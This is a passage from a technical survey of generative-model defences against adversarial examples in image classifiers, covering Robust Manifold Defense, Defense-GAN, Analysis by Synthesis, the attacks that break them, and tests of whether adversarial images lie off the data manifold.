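A strong attack can also serve for adversarial training. The Robust Manifold Defense trains a classifier with weights $\theta$ to give similar outputs for nearby generated images:

$$\min_\theta \; \mu \max_{z,z'} L\big(C_\theta(G(z)), C_\theta(G(z'))\big) + \frac{1-\mu}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, C_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

The maximum is over pairs at most $2\eta+2\varepsilon$ apart, and $\mu$ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is the ordinary training loss. It is needed because a classifier that gave every image the same label with full confidence would minimise the first term.

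The distance limit is larger than before because the altered image no longer has to pass a check. A real image lies within $\eta$ of the generator's range, and the altered image can be up to $\varepsilon$ further away, so the last term in the triangle inequality is $\eta+\varepsilon$ instead of $\eta$.

Jalal and colleagues see two advantages over standard adversarial training. The attacker searches a space with far fewer dimensions, which should make the worst cases easier to find, and the pairs don't have to resemble any particular training image. Searching for pairs among all possible images would be pointless, since most of them are meaningless.

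They also argue that protecting the classifier against such pairs is enough to protect real images, provided the generator is good. This is true if the classifier receives only generated images, as in Invert and Classify. But a classifier that receives the altered image $x'$ itself can misclassify it and still classify the nearby generated image correctly, because the triangle inequality limits the distances between images, not the differences between the classifier's outputs.

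*Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found this weakness in practice. The researchers projected ImageNet photographs onto a generator's range, so the generator could produce every image in the dataset. Adversarial training in latent space then improved accuracy on clean images and resistance to attacks within the range, but ordinary pixel attacks still broke the classifier. Training on both kinds of attack made the classifier about as robust to pixel attacks as standard adversarial training did.

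### The MNIST classifier

For MNIST, Jalal and colleagues combined the two kinds of training. They started with a classifier trained for 200 passes through the data with 40-step PGD, at an $L_2$ budget of 1.5. They then ran about ten cycles of further training. In each cycle, they found 50 pairs with the overpowered attack, updated the weights once to bring the classifier's outputs for each pair closer together, and ran five more passes of PGD training. The paired images came from a variational autoencoder, not a GAN.

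This table gives accuracy on the MNIST test digits under white-box PGD with 40 steps. TRADES is a form of adversarial training published in 2019.

| $L_2$ budget | PGD training | TRADES | Robust Manifold Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| 2.5 | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |

With 100 steps, the figures for the new classifier fell by only 0.01 and 0.05 points.

These are large gains for such a small intervention. Ten cycles contain about 500 pairs and ten updates, alongside some 50 extra passes of PGD training over 55,000 images. The paper's explanation is that PGD training eventually reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images but levels off at about 90% on the test images. On this account, the pairs push the classifier out of that state so that further training can find a better one. Replacing the pairs with random changes to the weights could test this,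 but the paper reports no such control.

### An accuracy that barely falls

When the budget rises from 1.5 to 2.5, the new classifier loses one percentage point of accuracy, while the classifiers trained with PGD and TRADES lose 14 and 22. The small loss resembles one warning sign of masked gradients, which is that a larger budget does not make the attack more successful. A very robust classifier could also lose this little, but it would have to be far more robust than comparable ones. In tests by Croce and Hein, the accuracy of an MNIST network trained with $L_2$ PGD fell from 83.6% at a budget of 1.5 to 39.2% at 2.5.

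Croce and Hein's results also show that PGD can badly overstate robustness. Their attack, FAB, repeatedly approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface and moves towards the point on that surface nearest the original image. It uses the direction of the gradient but not its size, so a nearly flat loss does not stop it. On an MNIST network trained against $L_\infty$ attacks, PGD with 100 random restarts left 77.0% accuracy at an $L_2$ budget of 1.5, while FAB left 12.2%. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) likewise found that a PGD attack repeated many times could overstate $L_2$ robustness on MNIST by up to 50.4 percentage points.

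In one case, the problem was the scale of the logits. A CIFAR-10 network was 90.2% accurate under PGD with the cross-entropy loss. When Croce and Hein divided its logits by a million, which doesn't change any predicted label, the same attack reduced accuracy to 12.9%. A larger step size reduced it to 2.5%, and FAB reduced it to 0.3% without rescaling.

PGD does not always fail like this. On Croce and Hein's network trained with $L_2$ PGD, the one most similar to the Robust Manifold classifier, PGD worked about as well as FAB. The high figures for the new classifier may therefore be correct, but results from PGD alone are not enough to confirm them. Jalal and colleagues do not report testing the classifier with the latent-code attack that broke Defense-GAN.

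*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) reports a more thorough test of a new classifier. The attacks included some that use gradients, some that use only the output scores or the final label, some transferred from other networks, and one designed for that classifier.

No one appears to have independently tested the Robust Manifold classifier in this way, although its code and weights are public. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* mentions the adversarially trained version but does not evaluate it, and the 2020 attack by Chen and colleagues targets Defense-GAN and a different generative classifier. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) calls the method's formulation foundational for its own approach, which uses generative models to represent natural variation in images.

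### Faces and the need for a good generator

Jalal and colleagues also tested the method on CelebA, using a type of GAN called BEGAN and a classifier that labels faces as male or female. They searched for pairs of faces at most about 1.57 apart, or roughly 0.014 per colour value if the difference is spread evenly. After the search, 93% of the pairs were close enough to count under a somewhat looser limit, and the classifier gave the two faces different labels in 57% of these. The two faces in a pair often differed in small but meaningful ways, such as facial hair or the width of the eyes.

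After adversarial training on such pairs, a new attack found different labels for only 22%. The classifier had also become less confident about borderline faces. The table gives its accuracy before and after this training, along with that of the original classifier without Invert and Classify:

| Attack | No defence | Invert and Classify | Invert and Classify, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 84% | 90% |
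| Overpowered attack | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| FGSM, budget 0.1 | 0% | 80% | 77% |
| PGD, budget 0.05 | 0% | 70% | 84% |
| PGD, budget 0.1 | 0% | 62% | 75% |

The figures for the overpowered attack are hard to reconcile with the text, which says that the projection altered the images, so none of the pairs changed the label given by the complete defence. The 0% for Invert and Classify presumably rests on the assumption of a perfect projection. Jalal and colleagues solved this problem by averaging over noise, but they do not report doing so on faces. The FGSM and PGD results probably come from attacks that ignored the projection, since the paper describes it as an obstacle to both.

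The projection alone lowered accuracy on clean faces from 97% to 84%, and training recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Jalal and colleagues say the main limitation of their approach is that it needs a good generator. A poor generator requires a large $\eta$, which allows pairs of very different images. On MNIST with $\eta = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 1.5$, the training would penalise different outputs for images up to 7 apart, even though two randomly chosen digits are only about 10 apart. Many such pairs would show different digits, and the classifier would learn not to distinguish them.

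The generator's flaws can also affect training directly. Even on MNIST, training on too many generated pairs could make the classifier fit the generator's artefacts so closely that it did no better than chance on real digits. Jalal and colleagues tried three, five and eight passes of PGD training between batches of pairs, and five worked best.

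## The 2020 attack that retraces the projection

BPDA had replaced the gradient through the projection with a crude approximation, and the 2019 attack on Defense-GAN avoided computing it. In July 2020, at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Chen and colleagues presented an attack that estimates this gradient from a few steps of the search for the nearest image. The attack fooled two defences with smaller changes than earlier attacks had needed, but they concluded that both defences still protected about as well as adversarial training.

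### Where BPDA goes wrong

In a BPDA attack, part of the attacker's change has no effect because the projection discards it. This part is largest when the generator has a short latent code, because such a generator can closely match few images.

With the two-pixel generator $G(z) = (z, z)$ and a classifier that uses only the first pixel, BPDA needs a change of length 0.2 to darken that pixel of the reconstruction by 0.1. An attacker who knows the true derivative needs a change of only 0.14, so BPDA makes the defence look stronger than it is.

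### Five steps back, five steps forward

The new attack looks for the image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + \lambda \max\big(h_y(x') - h_{y'}(x'),\, 0\big)$$

where $h_y$ and $h_{y'}$ are the defended system's scores for the true class and a wrong one. As in the Carlini-Wagner attack, a binary search sets the weight $\lambda$. The difficulty is that the scores depend on the code $z^*$ that the defence finds, so the attacker needs to know how $z^*$ moves when $x'$ changes.

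Chen and colleagues first run an ordinary optimiser to find $z^*$. From there they take about five gradient ascent steps, which increase the reconstruction error, and then the same number of descent steps back towards $z^*$. They differentiate only through the descent steps, update the image, and repeat the procedure 75 times.

For the image $(0.7, 0.5)$, the best code in the two-pixel example is 0.6. If the first search stops at 0.59, five ascent steps with a step size of 0.1 move the code to 0.546, and five descent steps bring it back to 0.596. The attack sets the step size using a short trial run, favouring one that moves the code far from $z^*$ during ascent but still lets descent bring it back.

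The attack also uses two starting images, the original and an adversarial image within the generator's range, and keeps whichever result is closer to the original. The 2018 attack on an ideal projection used similar starting images.

### Why a few steps are enough

There is an exact way to compute the derivative, called implicit differentiation. At $z^*$ the slope of the reconstruction error $\mathcal{L}(x,z)$ with respect to $z$ is zero. When the image changes, $z^*$ has to move so that the slope stays zero, which gives

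$$\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial x} = -H^{-1} g, \qquad H = \nabla^2_{zz}\mathcal{L}, \quad g = \nabla^2_{zx}\mathcal{L}$$

Chen and colleagues rejected this method because it requires inverting $H$ at every update, which is slow for long latent codes. But their codes had at most 64 numbers, and a matrix of that size is easy to invert. They compared their attack with BPDA and NES, a black-box method that estimates gradients from random changes to the image, but not with implicit differentiation, which would have been a natural baseline.

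The short run of descent steps approximates the same formula. By the unrolled calculation for Defense-GAN, each step multiplies the derivative so far by $A = I - \eta H$ and adds $B = -\eta g$. After $K$ steps from a fixed start, with $A$ and $B$ roughly constant near $z^*$, the result is

$$B + AB + A^2B + \cdots + A^{K-1}B$$

The infinite series adds up to exactly $-H^{-1}g$. In the two-pixel example, the first five terms add up to 0.461, or 92% of the correct value of 0.5.

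The proof in the attack paper builds partly on *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (2018), in which Shaban, Cheng and colleagues showed that the error shrinks exponentially with $K$ if the inner loss curves upwards in every direction around the minimum. The rate depends on the curvature in the flattest direction. If that is a fiftieth of the curvature in the steepest direction, and the step size suits the steepest direction, five steps recover only about 10% of the derivative in the flattest direction.

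Shaban and colleagues proved that, under stricter conditions, such a gradient gives a direction that improves the outer objective even with only one step. Their guarantee of reaching an exact stationary point also requires that the direct and indirect parts of the gradient not work against each other. This attack doesn't meet that requirement, because one term pulls the image back towards the original while the other pushes it across the decision boundary. The attack may therefore settle on a somewhat larger change than necessary.

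### Starting the search from an encoder

Each update to the image requires a new search for $z^*$. To shorten the search, Chen and colleagues train an encoder, a network that estimates a code from an image. They make its training images by drawing two random codes, mixing them in random proportions and passing the mixture through the generator. The estimate is only a starting point for the search, because using it as $z^*$ would give inaccurate gradients.

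With the encoder, a search on Defense-GAN takes 150 steps instead of 300. The attack therefore needs half as much computation as BPDA and a hundredth as much as NES, which runs 50 searches for every update. The advantage over BPDA comes from the encoder, not the new gradient, because BPDA also needs only one search per update and could also start from the encoder's guess.

*Invert and Defend*, by Lin, Samangouei and colleagues (2019), two of whom had worked on Defense-GAN, had already used an encoder to speed up the defence. The encoder is trained only on images from the generator. It provides a starting point that replaces Defense-GAN's random starts, so one search is enough. Under BPDA, accuracy was 87% on MNIST and 71% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 79% and 59% for Defense-GAN.

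BPDA had reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 55% in 2018, so the attack in this test was probably weaker or more tightly limited. Plain FGSM, aimed at the classifier alone, also lowered Invert and Defend's accuracy more than BPDA did, to 78% on MNIST and 28% on Fashion-MNIST. Chen and colleagues say their attack applies to this defence too, but they tested it only on Defense-GAN and a classifier called Analysis by Synthesis.

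### The distances

The table gives the average $L_2$ length of the changes on MNIST for generators with different numbers of latent dimensions. For Analysis by Synthesis, the earlier attack is one its designers made for it.

| Latent dimensions | Defense-GAN, new attack | Defense-GAN, BPDA | Analysis by Synthesis, new attack | Analysis by Synthesis, earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.76 | 11.60 | 4.85 | 6.16 |
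| 16 | 5.64 | 9.24 | 4.14 | 5.65 |
| 32 | 5.57 | 7.13 | 3.90 | 5.34 |

On Defense-GAN, BPDA needed changes 28% larger than the new attack did when the generator had 32 dimensions, and twice as large when it had 8. This would be expected if the generator's poor reconstructions weaken BPDA. Chen and colleagues suggest that BPDA worked as well as it did in 2018 because the generator used then had 128 dimensions.

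These pixels run from −1 to 1, so comparing the distances with other MNIST results requires halving them, from 5.57 to about 2.8 and from 7.13 to about 3.6. The classifiers also had to distinguish only two classes, 3s and 5s on MNIST and airplanes and horses on CIFAR-10. Turning a 3 into a 5 usually takes a larger change than turning it into the nearest of the other nine digits. This may be why 2.8 is larger than the 2.12 that the 2018 attack needed against an ideal projection.

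Chen and colleagues also plotted accuracy against distortion. At the same distortion, their attack reduced accuracy more than BPDA or NES did, on both datasets and for both defences. The curves come from 100 images, so chance could shift an accuracy near 50% by about ten percentage points.

### Analysis by Synthesis

*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* introduced Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), which has no separate classifier for an attacker to fool. It trains one variational autoencoder per class, so that one learns to draw only 3s, another only 5s, and so on. For each class $c$, it then looks for the code that best explains the image. Apart from constants, the cost is

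$$\ell_c(x) = \min_z \left[\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|G_c(z)-x\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{2}\|z\|_2^2\right]$$

The second term penalises unusual codes, and ABS picks the class with the lowest loss. To avoid poor local minima, ABS tries 8,000 random codes per class and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. Its clean accuracy on MNIST was 99.0%.

An attacker can compute gradients through this structure, although its designers wrote that it prevents this. The loss is already minimised over $z$, so a tiny shift in the best code leaves it unchanged to first order, and the part of the gradient that passes through the search is zero. The rest is $(x - G_c(z^*))/\sigma^2$, which the attacker can calculate from the reconstruction. To fool ABS, the attacker moves the image towards the wrong class's reconstruction and away from the right class's.

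The designers' own attack, latent descent, does nearly this. At each step it moves the image 1% of the way towards the best reconstruction from a wrong class. So the new attack probably achieves shorter distances on ABS less because of its gradient through the search than because of other features, such as its second starting image.

Latent descent was also not the strongest attack in the original tests. It needed a median change of 2.7, while a version of DeepFool with numerically estimated gradients needed 2.4, and taking the best attack for each image gave 2.3. The new attack's average for ABS with 8 dimensions is 2.4 on the same scale. The networks and tasks differ, but these figures give little reason to think that ABS is weaker than its designers reported.

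Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, replaced the separate autoencoders with one GAN whose generator takes a class label as well as a code. They argue that their method, unlike Defense-GAN, does not obfuscate gradients, because the image appears directly in the quantity that decides the label. They are right, for the same reason as with ABS. The method needs a lot of computation, at 20,000 steps per image (200 steps from each of ten starts for each of ten classes). Its accuracy was 97.5% on clean MNIST digits and about 96% under black-box FGSM at 0.3, but only 84.5% on clean Fashion-MNIST images.

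### When a better generator is a worse defence

Increasing the number of latent dimensions from 8 to 32 hardly changed the size of successful attacks on Defense-GAN, but it reduced the average size of those on ABS by 20%, from 4.85 to 3.90. Chen and colleagues traced this to the reconstructions, since an autoencoder trained on 3s could produce a convincing 5 with 32 dimensions but not with 8.

ABS depends on each autoencoder being bad at the other classes. Leaving out the penalty on unusual codes, suppose the right class's best reconstruction is a distance $r$ from the image and the nearest one from a wrong class is a distance $d$ away. After a change of length $\epsilon$, the first distance is at most $r + \epsilon$ and the second at least $d - \epsilon$. The label therefore can't change as long as

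$$\epsilon < \frac{d - r}{2}$$

A more flexible set of autoencoders reduces both distances. If $r$ falls from 2 to 1.5 while $d$ falls from 6 to 4 (invented numbers), the guaranteed radius shrinks from 2 to 1.25. The ABS designers computed a bound of this kind for their model and got an average of 0.69, assuming that the search always finds the best code.

### Holes in latent space

Chen and colleagues found that many of the images Defense-GAN passed to its classifier during successful attacks were ambiguous shapes that belonged to no class. They attribute this to "holes" in the latent space, which are codes that the generator turns into images unlike its training images. The projection is supposed to return a natural image, but near a hole it returns whatever best matches the input's pixels, even if the result looks unnatural.

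A result from Lin and colleagues also suggests that the closest image a generator can make is not always a natural one. On CIFAR-10, a direct search for the closest image gave a mean squared error of 0.03, and a standard classifier recognised only 44% of the reconstructions. Starting from the encoder gave a larger error, 0.08, but the classifier recognised 59%.

To try to keep the search out of the holes, Chen and colleagues added a penalty for Defense-GAN when the coordinates of $z$, taken together, did not look like draws from a standard normal distribution. The generator still produced unnatural images. The penalty is rather weak because it ignores the order of the coordinates. Shuffling them would leave the penalty unchanged but could produce a completely different image.

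For ABS, they penalised codes whose probability density was below a threshold, set at the 90% quantile of the values in the training set. This did not significantly improve robustness either. They concluded that holes are common in ordinary GANs and variational autoencoders and are hard to detect.

This is to be expected for Defense-GAN because its generator is continuous. If one code gives a 3 and another a 5, the images change gradually from one digit to the other along any path between the two codes. Such a path can consist entirely of codes typical of the distribution used in training, so a penalty on atypical codes would not affect these in-between images.

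Ghosh, Losalka and Black (2018), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks Using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, had expected holes to be rare in the part of the latent space that matters. Their defence uses a single autoencoder and gives each class its own cluster of codes. It labels an image by the nearest cluster, but rejects the image if its code is too far from the cluster's centre or its reconstruction is too far from the original. To get a 3 labelled as a 5, an attacker would have to find a code near the centre of the cluster for 5s that produces a picture of a 3. Ghosh and colleagues argued that few such codes would exist for MNIST because the latent space has only ten dimensions, so training covers it densely.

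In their white-box test, Ghosh and colleagues attacked 100 images from each class of MNIST and of SVHN, aiming at every other class in turn. The defence rejected or correctly classified every attacked image. The attack penalised large changes but set no limit on them, so it should have been able to turn some 3s into real 5s. Its complete failure therefore suggests that the attack was weak. Chen and colleagues list this defence among those their method can attack, but describe it as searching for a code for every image. In Ghosh and colleagues' design, an encoder supplies the code, and only rejected images go through a search. An ordinary gradient attack can therefore handle the path through the encoder.

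Chen and colleagues proposed fixing holes by limiting the generator's power, for example by matching the number of latent dimensions to the data, but left this for later work.

### Compared with adversarial training

In *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, Chen and colleagues reach a milder verdict than the title suggests. They state that Defense-GAN, despite its weaknesses, still provides "a protection comparable to adversarial training", and they say the same of ABS. They refer to an appendix for the comparison, and the main text gives no figures for an adversarially trained classifier.

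Other results support the claim for ABS on MNIST. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* reports that ABS kept 80% accuracy at an $L_2$ budget of 1.5 and 50% at 2.3. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept only 35% at 1.5, but it was trained against $L_\infty$ attacks. Croce and Hein tested a network trained with $L_2$ PGD, which is a fairer comparison. It scored 83.6% at 1.5 and 39.2% at 2.5, so ABS is about as robust. Under $L_\infty$ attacks with a budget of 0.3, however, ABS kept 8% and the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 88%.

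There is less evidence about Defense-GAN. Its 3% accuracy from 2019 doesn't contradict the claim, because it was measured at a perturbation budget of about 4.0, where a network trained with $L_2$ PGD would probably do badly too. But no result described here compares the two defences at a smaller budget with an attack as strong as the 2020 attack.

The claim can't extend to the full CIFAR-10 task. In tests by Lin and colleagues, Defense-GAN classified only 44% of clean images correctly, and ABS reached 54% in a preliminary experiment. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified 45.8% correctly under attack, slightly more than Defense-GAN did on clean images.

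## Tests of whether adversarial images lie off the image manifold

Projection defences rest on the conjecture that adversarial images lie off the image manifold. This off-manifold conjecture combines two claims, that common attacks push images off the manifold and that the manifold contains no adversarial examples. The second claim implies the first, because every successful attack would then have to leave the manifold. But the first could be true without the second if attacks leave the manifold only because that is the shortest way to a wrong label, and longer ways exist along it.

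A projection defence needs the second claim. If the generator can produce an image that fools the classifier, an exact projection returns that image unchanged, as in the 2018 attack on an idealised Defense-GAN. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, turned this into a precise statement. For an image $x$ that the generator can produce, let $r_{\text{in}}$ be the distance to the nearest generated image with a different label. Let $r_{\text{proj}}$ be the smallest change of any kind that alters the label once an exact projection stands in front of the classifier. Then

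$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, r_{\text{in}} \;\le\; r_{\text{proj}} \;\le\; r_{\text{in}}$$

The upper limit holds because the attacker can always submit the generated image. The lower limit follows from the triangle-inequality bound for Defense-GAN. Since the generator can produce $x$ exactly, a change of length $\|\delta\|$ moves the projected image by at most $2\|\delta\|$, and the label changes only if the projected image moves by at least $r_{\text{in}}$. An exact projection therefore protects almost completely against weaknesses outside the generator's range but not at all against those within it.

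### Common attacks do leave the manifold

An image's distance from a manifold is hard to measure when the manifold is unknown. To avoid this problem, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, made a dataset called FONTS from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. They knew exactly how each image was generated, so for any altered image they could search for the closest valid image of the same letter in the same typeface.

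They attacked classifiers with a form of PGD at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3. The closest valid letter to an adversarial image was almost always the original test image, so nearly all of the perturbation pointed away from the manifold. On EMNIST, a larger dataset related to MNIST, they approximated the manifold near each image by a flat surface through its 50 nearest neighbours and got the same result.

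However, a random perturbation would behave in much the same way. With the letter and typeface fixed, only six numbers vary in FONTS, and a random change to 784 pixels has on average less than 1% of its squared length along any six directions. The measurement shows that attacks don't follow the manifold, but not that they leave it more than a random perturbation would.

In *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, the same researchers give a reason to expect adversarial images to leave the manifold more than they would by chance. A well-trained classifier has a low loss on almost all natural images, so the loss barely changes along the manifold. The gradient of the loss must then be nearly perpendicular to the manifold, so attacks that follow the gradient move images off it. In the two-pixel example, the generator can only make both pixels equally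 bright. If the loss is constant along the generator's range, following the gradient brightens one pixel and darkens the other. But the argument cannot rule out adversarial examples on the manifold, because it assumes that the loss is constant there, which is false wherever the classifier makes a mistake on the manifold.

The supplement also points out that the distance measurement requires both the clean and the altered image, which makes it useless for detecting attacks. A defender has only the altered image, but can ask how probable it is under a generative model. The designers of PixelDefend had found that attacked images were less probable than clean ones. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built this test into the classifier itself. Their "deep Bayes" classifier learns the joint probability $p(x, y)$ of an image and a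 label, and picks the label using Bayes' rule:

$$p(y_c \mid x) = \frac{p(x, y_c)}{\sum_j p(x, y_j)}$$

Like Analysis by Synthesis, Li and colleagues' method uses variational autoencoders, but it estimates each probability from ten sampled codes instead of running a long search. One of its detectors rejects an image if $-\log p(x)$ exceeds a threshold, which they set to reject 5% of the clean training images.

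On MNIST, the detectors worked well against attacks with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3 or more. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10 (airplanes and frogs), the detectors based on probability missed attacks at 0.1, even though people could see the changes. PGD at 0.3 reduced the four generative classifiers to 2.3% to 29.7% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 89.3% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. On airplanes and frogs, the generative classifiers had 67% to 84% accuracy at a smaller budget of 0.05.

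In the main tests, the attacker knew about the classifier but not the detectors. Li and colleagues also tried an attack on both, which evaded detection more often but fooled the classifier less often. Gradient masking probably does not explain their results, because white-box PGD did much more damage than attacks that used a substitute model or estimated gradients.

The likelihood evidence supports the first claim for large perturbations of simple images. Smaller perturbations can fool a classifier without measurably lowering the probability. The probabilities are also imperfect. Li and colleagues cite a finding that existing generative models fail to flag some images quite unlike their training data. Two of Li and colleagues' own models correctly classified fewer than half of the clean images in the full CIFAR-10.

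### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues also tested the second claim by looking for adversarial examples among images that a generator can make. They counted an image as adversarial only if its original label was still the most probable under the true distribution of the data. Without this condition, turning a 5 into a real 6 would count as a successful attack.

The true distribution is unknown for real datasets, so they trained a separate generator for each class. A generator that has only ever seen 5s should produce only 5s. Each was a VAE-GAN, which combines a variational autoencoder with a GAN's discriminator. The attack encodes a test image as a latent code $z$ of ten numbers, then looks for the change $\zeta$ that solves

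$$\max_{\zeta} \; L\big(f(G_y(z+\zeta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le 0.3$$

where $G_y$ is the generator for the correct class $y$ and $f$ is the classifier.

The researchers attacked 2,500 test images and found adversarial examples on FONTS, EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA. These were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, and the changes resembled edits, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover, rather than noise. Some of the images were not strictly on the manifold because the generators were imperfect, and most of those for CelebA were not very realistic. On FONTS, the researchers could avoid this problem by also running the attack with the true generator. The classifiers still got some slightly rotated Bs wrong, although a slight rotation doesn't change the letter.

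Stutz and colleagues then varied the size of the training set from 250 to 40,000 images and trained five networks at each size. More data lowered both the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack. The two fell together closely on FONTS and EMNIST and less closely on Fashion-MNIST. The success rate of ordinary PGD barely changed. They concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary mistakes, which a large enough test set would contain.

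This implies that more training data should help a classifier protected by a projection defence, which receives only projected images, though it would do little for an undefended classifier under PGD. How much it helps depends on how much farther away the nearest misclassified image is when errors are rarer.

### Concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied whether adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, using synthetic data instead of images. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. Both the manifold and the correct label for every point are known exactly.

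They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. To attack it, they ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps, rescaling the point to its original length after each step so that it stayed on its sphere. They found misclassified points at an average distance of only 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

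An error can be this rare and still be close to almost everything because of how area is distributed on a high-dimensional sphere. Choose any direction as north. The height of a random point above the equator is then roughly normal with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.045 for $n = 500$, so nearly all points lie close to the equator. The errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single cap around a pole. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere begins 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 0.10, so a typical point is only about 0.10 away from it. In general, if a model misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

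$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This holds for any model, and the 60 networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to the limit. Doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 would require cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Better accuracy does make on-manifold attacks harder, as Stutz and colleagues found, but on the spheres it does so extremely slowly.

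A simpler network shows how such errors arise. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$, where the $z_i$ are the coordinates of the rotated input. It classifies every point correctly only if all 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$ lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million random ones, but 325 of its coefficients were outside this interval. On a random point, the errors from coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out, but an attacker can avoid this cancellation by moving the point along a single direction whose coefficient is wrong. With unlimited training data, the same network learned 500 correct coefficients and had no adversarial examples.

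An exact projection would not help any of the flawed networks, because it would rescale each point to lie on the nearer sphere, and the adversarial points already lie on one.

The spheres are a poor model of the dimension of image data. Each has 499 dimensions in a space of 500, while projection defences assume that the image manifold has far fewer dimensions than pixel space. Gilmer and colleagues' attack found no errors when the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, presents the sphere result as one reason why geometry matters for robustness, but says the result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold errors with codes of only ten numbers, so high dimension is not the only possible cause of such errors.

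### Images made from scratch

The attacks described so far start from an existing image and stay close to it. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) dropped this restriction. An "unrestricted adversarial example" is any image that people recognise and the classifier gets wrong, whether or not it resembles an existing image. Three of the paper's four authors had also worked on PixelDefend.

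They used a GAN whose generator takes a label $y$ as well as a code $z$, and which comes with an auxiliary classifier $c$. Starting from a random code $z^0$ of $m$ numbers, the targeted form of the attack minimises

$$-\log f\big(t \mid G(z,y)\big) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\, 0\big) - \lambda_2 \log c\big(y \mid G(z,y)\big)$$

The first term makes the classifier under attack choose the wrong label $t$. The second keeps the code near its starting point, because otherwise every search for a given digit might end at the same image. The third favours images that the auxiliary classifier still labels as the intended digit, in the hope that it makes different mistakes from the classifier under attack. *AT-GAN* (2019) points out that the third term cannot guarantee that the image looks realistic to a person.

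Song and colleagues therefore had five workers label each image. Workers could also mark an image as not a legitimate digit, and the majority vote set the final label. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority vote matched the official labels 99.6% of the time.

"Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models" reports attacks on two certified MNIST defences, with proofs that perturbations of up to 0.1 can fool them on at most 35.0% and 5.8% of digits respectively. For each of the ten digits, the attack produced 1,000 images that the classifier got wrong. People saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the images made for the first defence and 88.8% for the second. The lowest rates were for 1s, at 48.3% and 57.3%. These figures are the share of misclassified images that passed the human check, so they don't show how common such images are in the generator's range. They also don't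 contradict the proofs, which cover only small changes to existing images.

The experiment answers Morlock and Wang's objection that an attack through latent codes may simply turn one digit into another, because people checked the results and most images passed. An ideal projection would therefore let real adversarial examples through. A defender could reply that the system is claimed to protect only images close to real ones, but Song and colleagues argue that any image that fools the classifier without confusing people is a potential threat.

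### A limit for every classifier

Fawzi and colleagues also proved that small changes along a generator's range can alter the label given by any classifier whatever. They assume that each image is $g(z)$, where $z$ is a vector of $d$ independent standard normal numbers, and that $g$ is smooth. In the simplest version, two codes a distance $t$ apart give images at most $Lt$ apart, for some constant $L$. If no class contains more than half of the images, the share of images whose label changes somewhere within a distance $\eta$ along the range satisfies

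$$\mathbb{P}\big(r_{\text{in}} \le \eta\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}$$

For $\eta = 2L$, the right-hand side is 0.83. If the codes have 100 dimensions, $L = 1$, and images are scaled to have the same average length as their codes, a typical image has a length of about 10. At least 83% of images are then within a distance of 2 of an image with a different label. That distance is about a fifth of a typical image's length, but with 10,000 dimensions it would be only 2%.

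The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a fact about normal distributions. If a set of codes has probability $\Phi(a)$, then the set of all codes within a distance $t$ of it has probability at least $\Phi(a+t)$. For each class, the proof applies this to the codes of all the other classes, which together have probability at least one half. The enlarged set therefore covers most of the codes in that class, and each of those is close to a code with a different label. Because the generator is smooth, codes that are close together produce images that are close together. A classifier is least vulnerable when its boundary in latent space is flat, and much more vulnerable when the classes form a checkerboard of many small regions.

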